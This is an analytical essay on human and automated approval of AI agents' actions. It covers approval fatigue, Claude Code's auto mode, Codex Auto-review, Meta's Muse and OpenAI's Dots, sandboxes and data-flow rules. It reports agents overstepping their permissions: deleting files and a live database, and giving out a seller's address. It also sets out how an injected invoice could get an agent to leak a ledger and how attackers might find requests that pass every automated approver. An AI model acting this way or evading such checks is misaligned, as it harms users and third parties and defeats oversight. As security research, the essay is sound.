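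Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked people whether anything had seemed unusual, and generously counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing something. The share who noticed was 8.6% when the only warning was a notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

The differences between the warnings are less certain than they appear, because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. It describes three groups of about 100 people in one place, but lists sizes of 183, 60 and 60 in another. Its percentages also measure whether people noticed something odd, and a person who notices may still carry on.

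The interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% when they were using the assistant to search the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task, which is much closer to the theft of a ledger. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a false citation is quicker to check than a mailbox. The alert appeared only when the assistant produced something suspicious, so a real product would need software that could recognise the attack before it could warn anyone.

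People's confidence in their ability to spot problems made no difference. Those who rated their ability highly noticed the harmful request 8.0% of the time and the rest 8.9%, a gap easily explained by chance. A firm may therefore gain nothing by choosing its most confident employee to supervise the agent.

People might catch more by supervising an agent live than by answering a prompt. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied live supervision on websites that used dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The 22 participants did half of 16 tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could pause the video or reject the agent's actions.

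People fell for fewer tricks when they supervised the agent than when they browsed alone. Supervisors did better in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally well in 4 and worse in 2. When a box was already ticked, for instance, 80% of people avoided the trap as supervisors, compared with 33% on their own.

Much of the credit for this success may belong to the agent rather than its supervisors. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the trick in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five, the ones that resemble a confirmation step, the share of supervisors who avoided the trick was 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%.

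Supervisors also saw less of the page. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." They reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they browsed alone, even though they avoided more of them. A supervisor who follows the agent's path this closely will check whether each step fits the task, and a good injection produces steps that fit.

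### Browser warnings

Security researchers debated this question about web browsers long before there were AI agents. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users turned back at 90% of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and 75% of Chrome's. Many researchers had believed that users clicked through every warning.

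That is far better than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, probably because browser warnings differ from agent prompts rather than because people were more careful in 2013. A browser shows a malware warning only when software has already judged the site dangerous, so the warning is rare and usually right. It fills the window, and turning back often means only choosing a different search result. A coding agent's prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, looks the same each time, and holds up the user's work until they approve it.

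Akhawe and Felt's other figures fit this explanation. Users continued past a third of Firefox's warnings that it couldn't verify a site's identity, and 70% of the equivalent warnings in Chrome. A harmless site with a badly configured certificate can also trigger these warnings. Google's researchers later put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome to find out how much of the difference between the browsers came from the warning's appearance.

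These percentages overstate how often people were fooled, because ignoring a warning isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows that their employer's internal site has an expired certificate may be right to continue. With agents, refusing a command doesn't always mean that the user caught a harmful request, since they may only have disliked the command.

Familiarity with the source also affects whether people catch a harmful request. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings. Users consistently heeded warnings about sites they hadn't visited before, but were less predictable about sites they knew. If a bookkeeper judges an agent's requests the same way, an attacker will have an easier time breaking into the mailbox of a supplier the bookkeeper pays every month and using it to make requests than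 inventing a firm of auditors.

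## How far have products removed confirmation steps, and why?

Many users stopped answering their agents' permission prompts before any company removed the prompts. The clearest figures come from coding agents, which can ask for approval hundreds of times a day and give programmers several ways to turn the prompts off.

### Users dropped the prompts first

Before August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant a programmer couldn't start a large task and walk away.

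A user who tired of approving commands could write an allow rule, a line in the program's settings that approves a kind of command in advance. They could also start the program in bypass mode with an option Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions". A safer alternative was a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where a command can do little damage. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

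Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). That share was rising by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Allow rules often permit much more than they seem to. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. (It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) A Python program can read, send or delete almost anything the user can. If planted text gets one of these users' agents to run a short program that uploads the ledger, the user sees no confirmation prompt.

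These habits help an attacker even when most users are alert. In the invoice example, if a quarter of the agents are in bypass mode and the rest have the 75.8% approver, the break-even number of firms falls from about 18,000 to about 9,700.

Some of the resulting damage is on public record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from public bug trackers and involving at least 13 agent products. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, usually because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode". Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, while 130 involved an agent that simply did the wrong thing. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% caused harm that nobody could fully undo.

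The 80 reports are 28% of the 290, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The two figures aren't comparable enough to suggest that skipping the prompts hardly raised the risk, because they come from different products and periods, and 83 of the 290 reports describe flaws that hadn't yet hurt anyone. People who knowingly turned off the prompts may also be less likely to file a complaint afterwards.

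An exception made for a sensible reason can stay in force after it is needed. In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its deletion protection to clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Wang and colleagues call the general pattern scope creep. Each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and the products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

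### Claude Code makes automatic approval the default

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It began as a research preview for business teams. Anthropic warned that the second model might let some risky actions through, and recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments.

Less than five months later, on August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Large companies and developers who pay by usage at first kept the old default, but Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, no longer lists that exception. In recent versions, any interactive session in a terminal or the code editor VS Code starts in auto mode unless a user or administrator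 changes the setting. The mode that asks a person for confirmation is now called Manual, although its name in the settings file is still "default".

Since the August change, software has replaced human review for users who used to read every confirmation prompt, but users with a broad rule allowing Python commands get more scrutiny than before. This is because auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

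Users in bypass mode had the most to gain because they had no approver. But Anthropic didn't switch anyone who had already chosen a different default. At most, those users saw a single message offering auto mode. The change applied automatically only to people who had never set a preference, and they were still answering prompts unless they had written allow rules. Whether they are safer now depends on how the approver compares with a person, which the next section examines.

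The October change matters more for the invoice attack, because a bookkeeper is more likely to use a general Claude app than a programming tool. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published cover only Claude Code. Evidence that an approver can recognise a destructive command doesn't show that it can recognise a fake auditing firm.

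### Codex asks at the edge of a sandbox

Early versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offered three presets called "suggest", "auto-edit" and "full-auto", each giving the agent more freedom than the last, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), a guide for programmers. OpenAI has since split this choice into two settings. The sandbox setting limits what Codex can touch, typically to the current project folder, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask the user.

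Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside it. A stricter policy makes it ask before running any command outside a trusted set, and a third, "never", removes the prompts. OpenAI calls the combination of "never" and no sandbox "full access", which is Codex's version of bypass mode.

OpenAI also has an automated approver, Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI says one reason for using a separate agent is that the main agent is trained to finish the job and may treat an approval as an obstacle to get past. As of May 2026, though, the user was still the default approver in Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex's requests to operate other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

 

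In the spring of 2026, both Codex and Claude Code still sent approval requests to a person by default, but coding agents had always differed in which actions required approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six of them. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor edited files in the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked first.

A sandbox that blocks network access protects the ledger better than a tired approver can, because the agent has no way to send the file out. But sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, and some products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. The same study found that when these offers keep appearing, users tend to turn the sandbox off.

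### Personal assistants still ask about money

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two assistants launched in September 2026, brought the same choices to people who have never written an allow rule. Both keep working after the user closes the app, so a confirmation prompt may go unanswered for hours.

| Product | What it does without asking | When it still asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Whatever the automated approver allows | After repeated blocks, or where a rule requires it |
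| Codex with the "on-request" policy | Work inside the sandbox | Before going beyond the sandbox, unless Auto-review is on |
| Muse | Lower-risk tasks that the user authorised earlier | Before sensitive actions, including every purchase |
| Dots | Whatever the user has chosen to leave to it | Before every purchase |

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions like sending an email or buying something. A second agent, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and decides whether to allow an action, block it, or ask the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or time period. Meta executives told Axios that they had approval fatigue in mind.

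Purchases have the strictest confirmation requirements. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each one needs its own approval, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a card. ChatGPT Wallet also requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user sees the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with something like a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time, so the confirmation step may change.

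The companies have a commercial reason to keep the purchase prompt for now. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. The prompt also takes little effort from users, who might see a few in a week.

The rules for everything else are looser. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what the assistant can do on its own and can pause it at any time. In one example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television has become cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, a dot helps rearrange volunteers' shifts, and OpenAI doesn't mention any approval.

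Dots will also soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). That could let an attacker send text directly to the agent, without first having to get it into the user's mailbox.

A standing permission can let an agent do more than the user expects. Matt Robb, a Muse user in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had turned on a setting that let Muse reply to messages. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before inviting anyone over. He was out when the buyer arrived, and *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the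 buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

Meta was investigating in late September, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. Nobody attacked Robb, but the buyer was a stranger whose messages Muse read and acted on. A burglar could have used the same conversation to ask for an address and when the owner would be away.

### How common is it to let agents act alone?

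Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen could ask for approval during a task, 16 let users limit which folders or services the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules for its behaviour. They found no product that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as large-scale evidence that agents need human participation.

That evidence soon became dated. Auto mode was already in preview at the time of the survey, and by August it was the default in one of the best-known products the survey covered. Companies may have kept people involved partly because they didn't yet trust the alternatives. Auto mode still sends some decisions back to the user, so the model doesn't decide everything alone.

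Limits on an agent's reach can also fail without anyone approving a bad action. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October. Seventy percent said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That figure could include organisations that dropped approval for only one minor task. About three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

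Of the same respondents, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. A firm that drops a confirmation step and has no full record loses its chance to stop a theft and may also be unable to find out how it happened.

### Some steps are coming back

*Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple plans stricter controls on Full Disk Access, the Mac permission that lets a program read sensitive files, messages and browsing history. The operating system enforces this permission, so an agent's own bypass mode can't override it. But like any standing permission, it still applies when the agent later reads planted text.

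According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for confirmation even in bypass mode before certain deletions of critical folders and before using any tool that the user or the company has marked "ask". Newer versions can also block the agent from reading files outside its working folders. When that block is on, a command that tries to read such a file brings up a prompt in every mode. These exceptions are narrow, and users in bypass mode can turn off the prompt for deletions.

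Some customers have restored human review for certain actions. For *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that like auto mode. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but reviews each comment on a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

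### Who gains and who pays

Vendors have an obvious reason to remove prompts because customers pay for finished work. Anthropic reports that business-plan users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who didn't, but keen users may well have produced more anyway. More proposed changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

Anthropic also says that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This figure reflects how many interruptions the company removed, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. The longer runs still matter commercially because they let Anthropic sell models meant for hours of unattended work. One of Zhou's agents at Nuro ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready by the end.

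Keeping the prompts might not have kept users safe, because so many were already avoiding them. At Gusto, prompts were pushing engineers towards bypass mode, and Zhou had begun building his own automated approver before Anthropic released one. His version approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. For users like these, an automated approver may be an improvement even if it is worse than an attentive human. In August, Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing its approver uses, which removed one reason to go without it.

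The losses fall mostly on customers. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that regulators and courts hold the organisation that switched an agent on accountable for what it does. If that is right, a customer whose ledger is stolen bears the cost while the vendor still collects the subscription, although the vendor will lose customers if its product becomes known for thefts.

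Removing a confirmation step is reasonable when the person who saves the time also bears the loss, and the loss is small or reversible. For example, a programmer can let a coding agent work overnight on a copy of the program, skip hundreds of small questions, and review the finished change before it takes effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* extends this idea to all of a computer's files with a system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and interrupted the user less. The system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because holding back changes doesn't undo a leak.

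Dropping the confirmation step is a worse trade when other people bear part of the loss. The bookkeeper's ledger contains suppliers' account numbers and customers' prices, and neither the suppliers nor the customers agreed to let an agent email it unsupervised. Suppose dropping the step saves the firm $300 a year in working time but raises the yearly chance of a leak by one percentage point. A leak would cost the firm $10,000 and its suppliers and customers $40,000. On average, the firm gains $200 a year and will sensibly drop the step, while its suppliers and customers lose $400 a year.

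Some of those outsiders can protect themselves. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and Steele reports that other retailers and service providers have banned agents too. A small supplier can't do much about how its customers' agents handle an invoice. It has to rely on those customers to keep a person in charge of what leaves their firms, as Magnussen did with his emails, even though this takes up their time and much of the benefit goes to others.

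## How does an automated approver compare with a human one?

When Claude Code asks a bookkeeper to approve an action, the bookkeeper can reread the agent's explanation or open the invoice that prompted it. The automated approver that now does this job by default, a second AI model, can do neither. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the tool results, because planted text enters through them.

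In the invoice attack, the approver would receive the bookkeeper's request to reconcile the invoices, followed by a tool call to email the ledger to an outside address. It would never receive the note about the auditors, and nothing in the bookkeeper's request justifies sending the email.

### How Claude Code's approver works

An action can go through up to five steps:

1. Before the agent reads a web page, file or other tool output, a separate program scans it for planted instructions. If the program finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to what the agent reads.
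2. The agent proposes an action. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review, as do commands that the user has narrowly approved in advance.
3. A fast filter judges almost everything else. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and whatever it clears goes ahead.
4. A slower check reviews what the filter flagged. It gets the same material but reasons through it before deciding.
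5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The second step leaves a gap because the approver doesn't review edits inside the project folder. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these edits made up 36.8% of the changes Claude Code made in their tests. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file.

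The fifth step works only when someone is there to ask. In March 2026, unattended runs ended when they reached the limit on blocked actions. Under Anthropic's current rules, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so a hijacked agent can keep trying. If the approver had an independent 89% chance of catching each request, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of ten got through.

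### What it misses

Anthropic published the approver's first error rates in March 2026, for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

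The fast filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the slower check reduced that to about 40. But the slower check also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which increased the misses. With only 52 real cases of overreaching actions, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the approver treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic built the approver mainly for people in bypass mode, and wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

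If the approver caught real thefts at the same 94.3% rate as synthetic ones, the invoice attacker would need to target about 108,000 firms to break even. The real rate is probably lower, because Anthropic generated the synthetic thefts itself, whereas a thief would keep only the attempts that worked.

OpenAI calls Auto-review, its equivalent in Codex, "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so a person had to answer three approval requests instead of 720.

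People may well answer three questions more carefully than 720, much as they heed rare browser warnings.

In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also caught 99.3% of injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but the figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that their researchers often agreed.

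### Tests by outside attackers

For the August 2026 launch, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to attack both products. The company prepared 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as stealing data or committing fraud.

| Agent | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automated approver | 0 of 720 for each model |
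| Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

The zero is due mostly to the models rather than the approver. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without any approver, so there was almost nothing for it to stop. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with attack tests in general. When the model ignores an injection, it never proposes the harmful action, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have allowed it.

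The Codex result is more informative about approval because the unprotected model failed often. Auto-review mode reduced successful attacks by 69%, from about 137 to 42. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox and the approver both contributed to that reduction.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none were tailored to the models in the test. It also used its own browser connection, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and the figure for that version could be different.

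Still, a resistant model and an approver work well together. Suppose the invoice note works on 0.09% of agents instead of 1%. With no approver, the attacker needs about 57,000 firms to break even. If an approver also stops 89% of the remaining requests, the attacker earns an average of half a cent per target and spends one cent, so the attack loses money at any scale.

Attacks tailored to one product can succeed far more often than this. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60–80% of runs, in samples of only five runs each.

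Anthropic also worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic gave the approver more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the updated approver on attacks it had not shared. The approver caught about half of the attacks it had missed before the update, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

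Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the invoice example, that would raise the break-even number from 40,000 to 80,000 firms. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### Does it prevent harm in ordinary use?

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated approver.

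These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode causes harm. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automatic ones, so manual approval would be slightly safer. Anthropic didn't publish the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

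The users differed too. In May and June people had to choose auto mode, and those who did may have been more experienced or had easier work. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison is encouraging about accidents, but it can't show that the approver caused the difference, and it provides little evidence about deliberate theft.

### When every approver makes the same mistake

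The break-even formula multiplies the attacker's income by 1 − d, as if each approver decided independently. That is roughly right for people, because one bookkeeper may be tired and another may know the real auditors, and the attacker usually can't tell in advance which will refuse.

Automated approvers are much more alike than human ones. Anthropic says the fixed part of its approver's instructions, which covers how to interpret an action and what counts as permission, is the same for everyone. A request that gets past the approver on the attacker's own computer will probably get past it on many other people's, so the attacker only has to find such a request once.

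Suppose the approver catches 89% of harmful requests, as it did on the commands that Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved. If its failures are independent from one firm to the next, the invoice attacker makes 4.5 cents per target and needs about 44,400 firms to break even. If the attacker can spend another $2,000 to find a version that always passes, the fixed cost doubles to $4,000, but the margin returns to 49 cents per target and the attacker needs only about 8,200 firms.

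If S is the cost of the search, the break-even number becomes

N* = (F + S) / (pV − m)

The catch rate has disappeared from the formula. It now matters only to the extent that a better approver makes the search more expensive.

| Approver | Break-even number (N*) |
|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6% | about 4,740 |
| Person who catches 75.8% | about 18,000 |
| Automated, catches 89%, independent failures | about 44,400 |
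| Automated, shared failure that costs $200 to find | about 4,490 |
| Automated, shared failure that costs $2,000 to find | about 8,200 |
| Automated, shared failure that costs $20,000 to find | about 44,900 |

An approver with a shared failure is therefore worse than a careless person only if the failure costs less than about $320 to find, and worse than the alert person only if it costs less than about $6,800. The automated injection generator described earlier cost about $147 to train, which suggests that searches can be cheap. But it targeted agents without this kind of approver, so $147 can't be taken as the cost of defeating one.

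Searching adds pdV, or 44.5 cents, to an attacker's income from each target, so a $2,000 search pays for itself only after about 4,500 targets. Someone attacking a few hundred firms would earn more by sending the untested note and accepting the refusals. The approver's 89% is therefore least reliable against large attacks.

The two cases in the example are extremes. The same approver doesn't always give the same answer. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code's approver judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Companies can also add their own rules, so a request that passes at one firm may fail at another. A real attacker would probably find a request that passes often but not always.

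People can have shared failures as well, as with the approval box in Claude for Excel that hid the formula from every user.

### Patches, attention and alarms

Because everyone uses the same automated approver, a company can repair it for everyone, but it has no comparable way to correct thousands of tired human approvers. Anthropic now runs many of the checks on its own servers and can switch auto mode off from there, so that new sessions go back to asking people for approval.

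If a patch forces the invoice attacker to repeat the $2,000 search, the attacker needs another 4,080 targets to pay for it. But the patch has to arrive in time, because an attacker who reaches 100,000 firms in one night has already made about $45,000 after paying for the note and the search.

The automated approver also doesn't get tired, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent finish the routine work first.

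The vendor can also collect the refusals. OpenAI already monitors which commands Auto-review frequently flags. Suppose an attacker sends an untested note, the approver catches 89% of requests, each independently, and some refusals lead to an immediate shutdown. The attack then breaks even only if fewer than about one refusal in 400 leads to a shutdown. With the human approver, who caught 13.6% of requests, the threshold was about one in six.

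Refusals are much less useful as an alarm once an attacker has found a request that every victim's approver accepts. The vendor's best chance may be to notice the attacker searching for that request. An attacker who tests requests on the real product will trigger many odd refusals from one account, possibly on the vendor's own servers, before stealing from anyone. A careful attacker could spread the tests across accounts, but that adds to the cost.

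### Sandboxes

A sandbox avoids having to judge requests, so an attacker can't get past it by making a request more persuasive. The attacker has to find a technical flaw in the sandbox or some harm that it permits.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much this protection hinders agents. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under strict limits. Under the limits, the agents could reach only a fixed list of websites, could write only to a few folders, and had no administrator rights.

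Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of running the agents rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest increase in cost. Seven tasks were impossible under the limits, and on the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. They looked for another way to do the task, and many ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. For two tasks, the researchers ran one agent 100 times under each set of conditions, and its typical cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because it built workarounds.

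Much of the drop in success came from tasks that needed something the sandbox blocked. The success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%) on tasks where the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the limits, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on solvable tasks that needed a different solution. A company could sort its work in advance by whether it needs anything the sandbox blocks. Reconciling invoices that are already on the computer doesn't need the internet, so a strict sandbox should hardly hinder the bookkeeper until it's time to email the totals.

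Davidovich and colleagues measured the cost of the limits but not how many attacks they stop. Their sandbox let agents read files anywhere on the system, which would endanger the ledger if a permitted website accepted uploads from anyone.

### Rules about where data may go

Another kind of defence tracks where information came from and who may have it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives each piece of data a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources takes the most restrictive label among them.

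In the invoice example, the invoice is untrusted because an outsider wrote it. Once the agent has read it, every later decision counts as untrusted too, and the software blocks consequential actions unless a person approves them. One exception is sending data to people who are already allowed to read it. The attacker isn't on the ledger's list of permitted readers, so no wording in the note can get the ledger sent to them automatically. This makes the defence much less prone to the shared failure described above.

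More advanced versions keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The planning model can pass an invoice to another tool without reading it, while a separate model that can't take actions extracts the information needed.

The rules have had a reputation for reducing how much agents get done. Kolluri and colleagues report that agents using earlier versions completed up to 30% fewer tasks in a standard test. They argue that this comparison was unfair because the protected agent got no help from people, while the unprotected one had, in effect, unlimited approvals. In their own comparison, all the agents could ask for approval when necessary. The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model.

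| Agent | Requests to a person | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic data-flow rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Rules, with untrusted text hidden from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| The same, with a planner that knows the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

The request counts are totals for all the tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs. With approvals allowed, the first two agents completed the same share of tasks, even though the basic rules removed a third of the interruptions.

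If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the last agent can also ask the user once whether to trust the email, instead of asking for approval ten times. That saves effort, but a mistaken "yes" lets through everything in the email.

Most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a malicious request, although Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will refuse any that reaches them. The rules guarantee that the agent will ask the bookkeeper, but the ledger's safety then depends on the bookkeeper's answer. Asking less often may help, as long as the software explains that the request depends on untrusted text.

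These rules will always require a person to approve some requests. If the bookkeeper wants the agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, which is untrusted, so a person has to approve the payment. The rules also don't catch mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's influence.

A judging model can handle some of these cases more flexibly. In one task used by Sharma and colleagues, an agent must update a standing rent payment after reading a landlord's letter, and the correct new amount is 1,200. Claude Code's approver allowed that amount and blocked changes to 0 and 0.01. CaMeL, a system with strict data-flow rules, blocked all three. Progent, which has a model write a list of permitted actions for each task, allowed all three. This is only one of 97 tasks, but it illustrates why a company might want a judging model for ordinary work and fixed rules for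 the few things that must never leave its systems.

### Can people be left out?

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable, and give five reasons. Users' requests are imprecise, so a model that checks actions against them has an unreliable standard. Some of the missing facts exist only in the user's head, and no model, however capable, can work them out. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that guards it. A rule the user writes, such as allowing access to one folder, is more dependable than a model's guess about what the user wants. Finally, all 21 products in their survey kept people involved, though auto mode has since made that evidence out of date.

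The risk of an attacker fooling an automated approver is a weaker objection than it sounds, partly because people can be misled too. Claude Code's approver also doesn't read the planted text, so the attacker has to influence it indirectly, through the agent's actions. That can still work, and Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review could be misled.

The argument about missing facts is much better supported. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests that deliberately left the limits unclear, such as which old files to delete. The approver allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

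Yang and colleagues repeated the test on newer versions of three products. The approvers allowed 54% of the unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They did not block unauthorised actions at a statistically significantly higher rate than authorised ones. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

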